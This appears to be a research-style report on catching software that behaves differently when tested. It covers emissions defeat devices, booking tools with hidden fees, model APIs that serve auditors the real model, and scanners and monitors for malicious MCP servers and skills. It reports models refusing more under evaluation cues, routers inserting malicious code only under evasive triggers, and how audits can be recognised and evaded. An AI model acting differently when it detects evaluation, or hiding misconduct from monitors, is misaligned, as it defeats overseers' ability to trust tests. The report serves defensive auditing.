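Many programs can respond to the same input in several ways. For these programs, robust cleanness compares two inputs and requires every possible output for one to have a close match among the possible outputs for the other. It does not account for how often each output occurs. A booking tool that added a hidden fee in 1% of test sessions and 50% of live ones would be robustly clean, because both outcomes are possible in both settings. Ferrara's definition of a defeat device compares probabilities, so it does not have this gap.

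### Driving the official cycle slightly wrong

Volkswagen's software was very sensitive to small changes in driving. Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues report in *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions* (2018) that a 2013 VW Sharan would leave test mode within three minutes if somebody drove the official European cycle 5 km/h too slowly.

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned robust cleanness into a test of a real car, a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault engine. The procedure has four steps:

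1. Drive the official cycle on rollers and measure the NOx.
2. Design an altered cycle whose speed is always within $\kappa_i$ of the official one.
3. Drive the altered cycle, recording the actual speeds, because no human driver follows a profile exactly.
4. If the actual speeds stayed within $\kappa_i$, check whether the NOx is within $\kappa_o$ of the first measurement.

They set $\kappa_i$ to 15 km/h and $\kappa_o$ to 180 mg of NOx per km, a generous allowance when the legal limit was 80. They report two altered cycles. In the first, the car accelerated harder at one point in each of the four city stretches. It emitted 204 mg/km, compared with 180 on the official cycle, and passed. In the second, the car's speed varied smoothly from up to 5 km/h above the official speed to up to 5 km/h below it, about every 13 seconds. NOx rose to 584 mg/km, so the car failed.

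That is a large increase for such a small change, and Hermanns and colleagues call it an indication of doped software, but it does not establish a switch. Constantly speeding up and slowing down might produce more NOx for physical reasons, although the car's CO₂ emissions fell slightly, so it was not burning more fuel. The researchers also give only one reading for each cycle, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the same drive. The Mercedes C200 in the ICCT's protocol showed how large such variation can be on the road.

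### Letting a computer look for the cycle

The researchers had designed the Nissan's altered cycles by hand. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) automated the search for such cycles and tried it on two Audi A6 diesels, from 2020 and 2021. Since driving thousands of cycles would be impractical, they recorded the cars on ordinary roads and used the recordings to predict the NOx for any combination of speed and acceleration. A program then repeatedly altered the official cycle, usually keeping changes that brought the predicted NOx closer to breaking the contract. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes kept a change that moved the predicted NOx further away.

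| Car | Altered cycle | NOx on official cycle (mg/km) | NOx on altered cycle (mg/km) | Tolerance (mg/km) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan NV200 | Harder acceleration | 180 | 204 | 180 | Pass |
| Nissan NV200 | Wave added to speed | 180 | 584 | 180 | Fail |
| Audi A6, 2020 | Found by search | 86 (predicted) | 182 (predicted) | 88 | Predicted fail |
| Audi A6, 2021 | Found by search | 9 (predicted) | 11 (predicted) | 40 | No violation found |

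The search on the 2021 car found nothing worse in 100 runs. When the paper was published, nobody had driven the altered cycles in either Audi, so these results apply only to a model of each car.

That model is also badly suited to finding a switch like Volkswagen's. It predicts NOx from the current speed and acceleration alone, so it can't represent software that tracks how far the car has travelled or how long the engine has been running. And because all the recordings came from the road, a car with a hidden laboratory mode might never have used it while being recorded. The 2020 Audi's predicted failure therefore suggests that it emits much more NOx in some kinds of driving, but is little evidence of whether it recognises a test. Biewer and colleagues propose driving the worst predicted cycle on the real car and using the result to improve the model, which would help with at least the first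 problem.

A computer could run such a search directly on a booking service, since sending requests doesn't require a human driver. But thousands of slightly altered requests would look nothing like a customer's, and the provider could respond to that difference.

Even a long series of passes would not prove a product clean. Biewer and colleagues show in their 2019 paper that a robustly clean system passes every test their method generates, but passing them all does not guarantee that a system is robustly clean. A test reveals only one of the outputs that a system can produce, and others may appear later.

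### One leak at a time

For this kind of test, a booking service is more like a printer than a car engine. A car's emissions naturally change with its speed, so the contract has to allow for some difference. But a printout shouldn't depend on the brand of a compatible cartridge, and a hidden fee shouldn't depend on the customer's network address or client name. The evaluator can therefore keep the booking the same, change one detail that could reveal the evaluation, and expect the same outcome.

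Suppose an evaluator suspects that a provider adds fees only when requests come from the data centre that the live agent uses. The evaluator books the same flight and fare from London to New York for one adult, sometimes from the office and sometimes from the data centre. Everything else stays the same, including the account type and payment method. The evaluator then compares the amount charged minus the amount quoted, which should be zero in both cases.

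Hermanns and colleagues made this kind of comparison on an Audi A7, a model already known to limit its urea use when the urea tank was running low. On the road, it emitted 68 mg/km of NOx with a full tank and 187 mg/km with a nearly empty one. They read these figures from the car's own NOx sensor, using equipment that cost about $100, and note that this assumes the sensor's readings can be trusted. For the same reason, an evaluator should take the charge from the bank statement rather than the provider's receipt.

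An evaluator can't change some leaks without changing something else too. Replacing Duffel's test token with a live one also replaces its sandbox with real airlines, so a different result wouldn't show that the software had reacted to the token. The evaluator has to work within the live service and vary the other leaks there.

The evaluator's starting point also matters. Suppose the tool adds a fee only if the network address, the account history and the card all look live. An evaluator who starts with an obvious test and makes one feature at a time look live will never see the fee. An evaluator who starts with a session in which all three look live will see the fee, and will see it disappear when any one of them is changed to look like a test. The ICCT's protocol for cars used both starting points.

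The evaluator can also set every leak at random and record the settings. If each of the three has an even chance of looking live, all three will look live in one session out of eight on average, and 23 independent sessions give a 95% chance of seeing the fee at least once. The evaluator can use the same sessions to study every leak. With eight conditions instead of three, only one session in 256 would trigger the fee, and the evaluator would need 766 sessions for the same chance of seeing it.

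Testers can probe servers they don't run. *MCPGuard* (2026) sent malformed requests to 32 public MCP servers to see whether they followed the protocol, and all 32 accepted two kinds of invalid data during the initial exchange. The study was not designed to find hidden switches, and it sent each server only one request per probe. The Deadbugz server, which changed its tool descriptions after three calls, could have passed a check that short.

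### Ferrara's five axes

Ferrara proposes a more systematic version of this method for AI models, called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing (TADP). The evaluator keeps the task fixed and varies the input along five axes, each a kind of signal that a defeat device might use. This gives five numbers, each measuring how strongly the model's behaviour changes along one axis. A defeat device should produce a high number on the axis it relies on, while a model without one should have no number larger than its ordinary variation would produce.

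The last column of this table adapts the axes to a booking tool, which Ferrara does not do.

| Axis | What a model might react to | What a booking tool might react to |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pattern | Wording or formatting typical of tests | Invented names or standard test addresses |
| Metadata | Request headers, system prompts, the address that requests go to | Client name, network address, token |
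| Actor identity | Signs of who is using the model | Type and age of the account |
| Distribution fingerprint | Inputs that differ as a group from ordinary use | Unusual routes, timing or repetition |
| Oversight signature | Signs that somebody is monitoring it | An auditor's signed identity |

The metadata axis is too broad for tools because it combines several leaks that an evaluator would need to fix separately. More seriously, Ferrara acknowledges that the method would miss a device that relied on an axis nobody had named. None of the five axes clearly covers real consequences, such as whether a customer takes the flight or later cancels it, yet a tool with one-sided error might depend on them. The method also shows which kind of signal matters but not how the device works.

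Ferrara reports no experiments validating TADP. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) comes close to testing one part of it. The researchers gave four models prompts in six languages, keeping each prompt the same and changing a short note placed before it. With a note indicating a scored safety evaluation rather than deployment, models refused harmful prompts 13.8 percentage points more often and harmless prompts 3.9 points more often. Changing one cue can evidently expose a reaction to being tested. But the researchers chose cues they expected to matter, so the experiment doesn't show that TADP could find an unknown trigger.

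Ferrara also mentions a kind of trigger that detects the probing itself. An account that makes the same booking 20 times from 20 addresses doesn't look like a traveller's. Spreading the probes over many accounts would make them harder to notice, but the accounts would then have to be alike in every other way.

### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a hidden switch fires on a fraction $p$ of the evaluator's probes. The chance that $n$ independent probes trigger it at least once is

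$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the switch fires on 1% of probes, 100 probes have only a 63% chance of triggering it. Reaching 95% takes 299.

| Share of probes on which the switch fires | Probes for a 95% chance | Probes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last row applies when every probe contains a leak that triggers the tool's good behavior. If a provider never adds fees to requests from the evaluator's office, even a million bookings from that office won't reveal the fees. A clean result from 299 probes is therefore evidence only about sessions that resemble those probes, and removing a leak is more useful than adding probes that share it.

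The probes also have to be independent. If the provider chooses 1% of *accounts* and charges them a fee every time, 299 bookings from one account are no better than one booking, so the evaluator would need 299 accounts. When the fee appears only at payment, each probe also has to be a purchase.

These figures assume the evaluator recognises every fee as misconduct. If half of them went unnoticed, the evaluator would need 598 probes. The number rises much more if honest tools sometimes produce the same result by accident. Suppose 1% of charges are wrong anyway, and a switch raises this to 2% in sessions that look live. By a standard calculation, the evaluator would then need about 2,300 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

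### Separating a switch from ordinary variation

Researchers who study online advertising have faced the same problem, because websites show different advertisements from one visit to the next. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, prove that an analyst who lacks the code and has only limited control over the inputs can't detect with certainty how a website uses data. They recommend controlled experiments instead, and justify this by proving that information flows from an input to an output exactly when changing that input, with the others fixed, can cause the output to change.

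In an earlier study, Guha and colleagues visited Google twice with the same invented profile and once with a different one. If the advertisements differed more between profiles than between the two identical visits, the researchers attributed the extra difference to the profile. A booking evaluator could likewise make two identical sets of requests before changing anything, to learn how often quotes and charges differ on their own.

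The evaluator should then assign the leak to sessions at random and run sessions with and without it over the same period. Otherwise a fare rise on Tuesday could look like a reaction to the address used that day. Tschantz and colleagues favour a *permutation test* for analysing the results, because it requires little knowledge of how the website works. The test calculates how often shuffling the session labels would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

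For example, suppose 20 bookings from the data centre include six with a hidden fee, while 20 from the office include none. If the address made no difference, all six fees would fall among the data-centre bookings only about 1% of the time, so this is good evidence that the address matters. But small samples can reveal only large effects. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an experiment on AI models, compared ten responses with a cue and ten without. With ten bookings from each address, three fees from the data centre and none from the office would be weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce that split of three fees about 11% of the time.

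Testing several leaks, like testing several harness variants, produces more false alarms, so the evaluator should repeat any positive test with new bookings. Even a confirmed reaction may have an innocent explanation, such as a published policy of charging different fares in different countries. When the tool is an AI model, its answers vary so much that the evaluator needs statistical audits designed for model services.

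### Who sets the distances?

A different tolerance would have changed several of the car verdicts. The Nissan would have failed its harder-acceleration cycle with a tolerance of 20 mg/km, and the 2020 Audi would have passed with 100. Biewer and colleagues had a reasonable basis for the Audi's tolerance, which was the difference between the legal limits for road and laboratory tests, but for the Nissan they just chose a generous figure. They argue that generous terms can still provide convincing evidence when a manufacturer hasn't agreed to any, because an honest product should meet them easily.

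They suggest that manufacturers could advertise their tolerances so that buyers could compare them, or that the authorities could set them by law. For a booking tool, the tolerance would naturally go in the contract between the provider and the company using it. A provider might reasonably ask for some allowance, since fares can change between search and payment. But if both sides agree to ignore differences of up to €10, a provider can add €9 whenever a session looks live. The contract should therefore also limit the *average* difference between test and live sessions, because a small fee added often enough would show up in that average.

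Badly chosen distances can also make a contract impossible to keep. Biewer and colleagues show that this can happen when an input lies close to two standard inputs with very different outputs. Suppose a contract treats the Monday and Wednesday flights as standard and limits the fare change to €40 when a flight moves by one day. If Monday costs €150 and Wednesday €250, no Tuesday fare is within €40 of both, so even an honest provider would fail. Applying the distances to leaks and keeping the trip itself fixed solves this problem.

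When the outputs are charges, the distance between them is easy to define because both are amounts of money. But no measure of distance between outputs can detect a harm that leaves the output unchanged, such as copying a passport number.

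## Can a customer catch a remote model service that treats auditors better?

A customer can easily spot a hidden fee by comparing the charge with the quote. A service that sells answers from an AI model is harder to check, because even if the service is honest, its model can answer the same question differently each time. A customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether it came from a cheaper model or from chance.

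Suppose the booking company buys its agent's model through a reseller, at the price of a well-known model. Answering 1,000 requests with that model costs the reseller $10, and a smaller model would cost it $1 (both figures are invented). Using the smaller model for a random 10% of requests would save the reseller 90 cents per 1,000 requests. If it could recognise audit queries, it could send only those to the well-known model and save almost $9. Meta likewise used one model for the test and another for customers with Llama-4 Maverick, but the reseller could choose between models for each request.

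Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe such a service as a mixture. If $P$ is the distribution of the real model's answers to a prompt $x$, and $R$ is the substitute's, the customer receives answers from

$$(1-q(x))\,P + q(x)\,R,$$

where $q(x)$ is the chance that the service uses the substitute. It can depend on the prompt and on the customer's earlier requests. If $q(x)$ is zero for every audit query, all the auditor's answers come from the real model, and no test of those answers can reveal the substitute.

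### Four ways to hide a cheaper model

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examine four tactics:

- The provider serves a compressed copy of the named model, which stores each of the model's numbers in, say, 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.
- It mixes answers from the real model and a substitute at random.
- It recognises questions from public benchmarks and answers those with the real model.
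- It discloses as little as possible, returning text without the probabilities that the model gave to each word.

Classifiers that recognise a model by its writing style failed to identify compressed versions, and asking a model for its name doesn't reveal its size, version or compression. Randomly mixing in answers from a substitute model weakens any test that pools many answers, because most of the answers are still genuine. Benchmark scores are little use against a provider that recognises the questions. Cai and colleagues found that comparing word probabilities gives stronger guarantees than comparing text, but many services don't disclose those probabilities.

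An audit that relies on text can get more out of each answer by asking strange questions. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask services for random digits or coin flips, because each model is biased in its own way. They also estimate how much of the traffic the provider has replaced. Suppose that 2% of the real model's answers look odd by some measure, and 60% of the substitute's. If 19.4% of a service's answers look odd, the estimated share is

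$$\frac{0.194-0.02}{0.60-0.02} = 30\%.$$

At a true share of 30%, their audit caught the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. That average covers only pairs of models that the method had already identified as different enough. A provider could also spot these queries easily, because customers rarely ask a leading model to flip coins.

### Ranking one answer per prompt

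The Rank-Based Uniformity Test (RUT) of Zhu and colleagues uses ordinary questions instead. It requires a trusted copy of the named model that the auditor can run privately. The test has five steps:

1. Send an ordinary prompt to the service once.
2. Run the trusted copy on the same prompt 100 times, with the same settings.
3. Score all 101 answers by how unexpected they are to the trusted copy. At each point in an answer, the copy ranks every possible next token (a word or part of one) from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used. An answer whose tokens ranked 1, 1, 2 and 8 would score (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 2.08) / 4, or about 0.69.
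4. Calculate the share of the copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Repeat with 100 prompts, and test whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. About 10 of the 100 shares should then be above 0.9. If 25 are, the service's answers are too often surprising to the model that supposedly wrote them. To measure unevenness, the test sorts the $n$ shares from smallest to largest, $u_1$ to $u_n$, and compares each with the place it would have if they were evenly spaced:

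$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(u_k - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

It flags the service if an honest one would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time.

The customer repeats prompts only on the trusted copy, where the provider can't see them. An older method, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, compares two sets of answers character by character and needs several answers to each prompt. Zhu and colleagues ran it with 10 prompts, each sent 10 times. A provider that stores recent prompts could notice the repetition and switch to the real model.

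The test queries might still stand out to a provider. The prompts came from WildChat, which is public, so a provider could keep a list of them. Each query also limited the answer to 30 tokens, which few customers would want. A company could avoid the first problem by using its own past requests as prompts.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power, its chance of detecting a substitution, by simulating services that replaced anything from none to all of their answers. The table gives the average power over that range. A score near 0.05 is no better than the false-alarm rate.

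| What the service secretly used | RUT | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit copy | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit copy | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit copy | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit copy | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit copy | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

RUT was also better than MMD at detecting a completely different model, and it detected extra training on as few as 500 examples. Neither method reliably detected the 8-bit copies. That matters less if an 8-bit copy serves customers almost as well, but a customer who paid for the full version would still have overpaid.

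### Honest services also differ

When Zhu and colleagues tried RUT on commercial services, it flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. These results show that the answers differed from the trusted copy's, but not that either provider cheated. MMD flagged Mistral-7B at a third service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

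Such differences are common. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and their audit flagged 14. They attribute this to compression and to differences in the low-level code that runs the model. Providers also choose a temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, and may penalise repetition or add instructions of their own. An audit that flags every departure from one reference setup will therefore flag many honest providers.

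Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few answers that don't fit. Their test also needs the model's weights (the numbers that define it), but one answer per prompt is enough. For each answer, it adds up how surprising the tokens were to the trusted copy, subtracts the surprise that the copy would expect, and divides by the standard deviation:

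$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, $H_t$ is its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance, all calculated at the same temperature. API-TAIL chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the $z$ scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shared shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

To set a limit on atypical answers, the auditor runs the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary in temperature, penalties, precision and default instructions. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of atypical answers that 95% of honest audits would not exceed, then uses the largest of these numbers as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200. If a provider replaced 10% of the answers, about 20 would come from the substitute, and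 the audit would catch this only if at least eight of the 200 answers looked atypical.

Mei and colleagues audited 26 apparently honest services, and API-TAIL flagged each in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. But when they left the penalties out of the configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time. They had classed services as honest based on the services' documentation and a short check of their settings, so some of the 26 could have been secretly substituting answers.

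The substitution tests mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers from the researchers' own copy of the named model. The table shows the statistical power with 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had up to 400 and used the provider's default settings.

| Named model and answers | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Previous Qwen release | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
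| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous Qwen release | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Same previous release, on the developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If 10% of answers were substituted, 29 independent queries would give a 95% chance of receiving at least one of them, by the earlier probe-count calculation. API-TAIL needs hundreds of queries because a single substituted answer is seldom enough to reveal the substitution. An audit of 200 requests still costs less than $0.16 in charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

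Under the same rule for tolerating legitimate settings, RUT and MMD never detected 10% substitution in short answers. The earlier results are consistent with this because they averaged over much larger shares of substitution and assumed the auditor knew the service's settings. Mei and colleagues adapted both rival tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

The most worrying result is in the third row of the table, where API-TAIL caught the previous Qwen release 69% of the time when one company served it, and never when the developer did. Detection therefore depends on how the provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. The test also counts only unusually surprising answers, so a dishonest provider might be able to defeat it by choosing settings that make the substitute's answers more predictable, though Mei and colleagues don't test this. Zhu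 and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not try RUT against a provider that knew how it worked and rerouted the prompts most likely to expose the substitute.

### Auditing answers that have already arrived

In both sets of experiments, the simulated provider replaced answers at random and never tried to recognise the auditor. An ordinary prompt doesn't identify an outside auditor, but the auditor's account, payment card or network address still might, and a provider that recognises any of them can give that account the real model every time.

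A customer can do better than an outside auditor. RUT and API-TAIL need only one answer to each prompt, so the booking company could apply them to a random sample of the answers it has already received, without sending any audit queries. Neither paper tries this. An agent's requests, which are full of instructions and search results, look quite unlike WildChat conversations, so the company would have to set the threshold using requests similar to its agent's. A clean result would apply only to the company's own account, since the provider could still treat smaller or newer customers worse.

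Both tests also require the model's weights, which developers of closed models don't release. A reseller's customer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service, but that service is also remote and may change without notice. A customer who suspects the developer has no independent copy to compare with.

### Proof from the hardware

Because subtle or random substitution is hard to detect from text alone, Cai and colleagues also consider trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and model it has loaded. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's key and compares the model's fingerprint with the published one.

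Attestation could stop a provider from favouring auditors if every answer came with proof that the attested model produced it. Checking only once would not be enough, because the provider could send later requests to another machine. The fingerprint also has to cover the software and settings around the model. Otherwise, a provider could run the right model but shorten its reasoning for everyone except auditors.

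Cai and colleagues describe a trade-off between security, performance and providers' willingness to adopt the hardware. Getting providers to adopt it may be the largest obstacle, since a customer can't make a provider offer attestation, and a reseller that profits from substitution has no reason to.

### Substitution in the market

Researchers have found strong signs that some services sell one model and deliver another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models from each of three of them. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the answers from "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

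When the researchers knew the true model, the same method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, which would produce about one false match in 24. Not every mismatch looks like a way to save money, since one reseller's GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match supports a finding of substitution but does not prove it or show intent.

The right model can also perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers but scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's official service. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have cut the model's reasoning to save money.

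Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested 10 commercial gateways, which give access to many developers' models through one account. They too report silent substitutions, along with lost conversation history and bills that didn't match the published prices.

None of these findings shows that a service recognised an audit. Both teams used queries that were easy to recognise as tests, including competition mathematics problems and, in Lin and colleagues' case, a fixed answer format. A service that looked out for auditors could have passed by sending those queries to the real model, and it would have appeared honest in these studies. The services that failed either didn't recognise the tests or didn't treat them differently.

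Providers may soon have more reason to treat auditors better than customers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not tell the resellers about their audit, because that could have changed how the services behaved. Since then, public websites that test for model substitution have appeared, and some resellers use badges to claim that they have passed verification. If such a website always sends the same questions, a reseller can learn to recognise them and earn the badge by using the real model only for those questions.

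The closest measured case of conditional behaviour comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), which examined 428 routers, services that pass an agent's requests on to model providers. Nine inserted malicious code into the responses, and two used triggers designed to evade detection, such as delivering the attack only under certain conditions. This is evidence that some intermediaries already hide misconduct by acting selectively, but not that any of them serves auditors a better model.

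## Do code scans and runtime monitoring catch tools that misbehave only sometimes?

Many agent tools run on the customer's own machines, where the customer can inspect them, unlike a router or a model that runs on somebody else's. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local MCP servers, which run on the same machine as the agent's application, from remote ones. A company that installs a local server has its code and can watch it run, but with a remote server it sees only the requests it sends and the answers it gets.

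Some tools run partly on the customer's machines and partly on the provider's. A booking company might install a small package that forwards searches to the provider, which sets the price on its own machines. Someone reading the package's code could see whether it copies passport numbers to a third party, but not how the provider decides to add a fee.

| What the evaluator checks | What it can reveal | Must the tool misbehave during the check? | Remote tools |
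|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Manipulative instructions to the agent | No | Yes |
| Code | Harmful steps and the conditions that trigger them | No | No |
| Trial run | Files opened, connections made, answers returned | Yes | Answers only |
| Live use | The same, in real sessions | Yes | Answers only |

Reading the code has an advantage over any trial, because a switch that turns on misbehaviour is in the file whether or not anything triggers it, but the switch is hard to recognise.

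### Scanners that read descriptions

Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran the scanner mcp-scan on them. It flagged four, all with manipulative tool descriptions. The scanner mainly analyses descriptions and the ways data could flow between tools, so it had little chance of finding an attack in a tool's code. It also has to start a server to scan it, so any harmful start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

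King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, added harmful code to real MCP servers and tested Cisco's MCP scanner on them in its offline mode, which compares descriptions and input formats with fixed text patterns. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which a tampered server did harm and 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions, so a flag did not help identify the harmful sessions.

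The false-alarm rate slightly overstates the scanner's errors, because the 1,140 sessions include some in which the agent never used the tampered tool. Correctly flagging that server's description in those sessions would count as a false alarm. The detection rate is low because 52 of the 82 tampered versions left the tool list unchanged, so nobody could have caught them by reading it, and many of the others used manipulative wording that the scanner's patterns didn't cover.

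Both papers sort attacks by where they sit in a server or what they do, and neither has a category for attacks that depend on context. Their scores therefore don't measure how well a scanner detects attacks that depend on a hidden condition. A scanner that reads only descriptions can't see a condition in the code. A server that changes its descriptions after a few calls, as Deadbugz did, would also pass a scan made on connection.

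### Scanners that read code and instructions

Zhao and colleagues tried Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the source code and configuration, on the same 120 servers. It caught all ten servers with harmful start-up code and seven of the ten with harmful code inside a tool, but only two of the ten whose tools returned misleading answers. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

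*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that uses skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts that extend a coding agent. It includes 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The table shows five of the 12 scanner configurations it tested.

| Scanner | Main method | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
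| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

The scanners that use language models find far more because they can compare what a skill does with its intended purpose. They also raise more false alarms, since legitimate skills also install helper programs, run commands and request access keys. Guo and colleagues cite Snyk's count of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills in a public marketplace, or about 2%. At that rate, only about 8% of the skills that Sentry's scanner flags would be malicious, and a person would have to sort through the rest.

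The detection rates also depend heavily on the test set. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, four times its overall rate. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most of the skills delivered malware of a kind that antivirus engines recognise well. VirusTotal detected 9.1% of the 33 that stole passwords or keys.

An automated pipeline wrote 3,214 (81%) of the malicious skills. It kept a skill only if the intended behaviour appeared when an agent ran it in a sandbox for up to six minutes, or if the agent noticed and refused its hidden instructions. The pipeline would have discarded a skill that held back its behaviour because it detected the sandbox or was set to wait longer than six minutes, so none of these 3,214 skills could evade that test. Guo and colleagues checked the 703 collected skills by reading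 them, but did not sort them by trigger.

A scanner that reads files might do just as well on skills that hide their misbehavior in a sandbox, because it doesn't have to trigger that misbehavior to detect it. But this can't be confirmed with the benchmark, because the process that verified most of its skills also removed the ones needed for the test.

Scanning tool code on a large scale is feasible. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 90,200 tools from 10,121 MCP servers, using language models and conventional program analysis. In a sample of 100 servers, analysts reproduced 124 of 150 reported flaws in a sandbox. The study assumes that servers are honest and looks for mistakes an outsider could exploit, so it doesn't measure how well the method would find code that deliberately switches behavior.

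A trial can easily miss harm that depends on earlier events. About 31% of the reports involved a chain of tools. In one example, a server blocks dangerous commands typed directly, but another of its tools can save the same command in a script, which the server then runs. Analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chains they checked, and running the last step alone never reproduced the effect.

A similar search could list every place where a server's code checks the date, the client's name or the number of earlier calls. Many legitimate servers check these too, for instance to limit how often a customer can call them, so a person would have to judge each case. Zha and colleagues' analysis also doesn't cover the code inside outside libraries, an obvious place to hide harmful code. As with Volkswagen's firmware, code may also look harmless to someone who can't see the settings that control it.

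### Trial runs

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, a system that runs a server and examines its answers. It first plants distinctive marker values in the server's environment settings, its files and the requests. If a marker turns up in an answer, the server has passed that information to the agent. This can reveal a leaked access key even when nobody understands the code that leaked it.

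SandScope tried to run third-party servers from 91 code repositories and completed a basic trial for 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. In a more thorough trial of 33 of the 35, markers reached the servers' answers in 12, but some of these cases were harmless, such as an error message that repeated the request.

The trials also exercised only part of what the servers could do. According to their tool lists or source code, 19 of the 33 could communicate with outside services, but only five of those showed any sign of doing so during the trial. Tan and colleagues note that some tools need a login, a particular service or a realistic starting state before they do anything interesting, so they don't treat a run without findings as proof of safety.

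To avoid damage, SandScope skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they create, write, install or run something. A booking server's payment tool could easily fall into that group, and a hidden fee might appear only there. SandScope also puts markers into text fields and small constants into number fields, which can reveal the test because a traveller would not send anything like them. An evaluator can make the trial more realistic by planting believable but worthless access keys and by reusing real requests, though reusing requests raises the same privacy problems as any replay.

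Even a realistic trial run is still a test, and a local package can check both the request and the machine it runs on for signs that it is being tested.

### Watching live sessions

Monitoring live use avoids this problem because the sessions are real. If the company runs the monitor in every session, a tool can't use the monitor's presence to tell one session from another. A tool that behaved well whenever it detected the monitor would then behave well all the time. The company loses this protection if it monitors only some machines, or only the first month of use.

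King and colleagues studied the record of a program's system calls as a source of evidence. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network address. Their collection contains 4,047 agent sessions, with attacks delivered through tampered servers, poisoned files, web pages and other routes.

Falco, a widely used set of monitoring rules, flagged every one of those sessions, harmful or not. Its default rules treat starting a command shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, which makes sense on a web server, but coding agents do both constantly.

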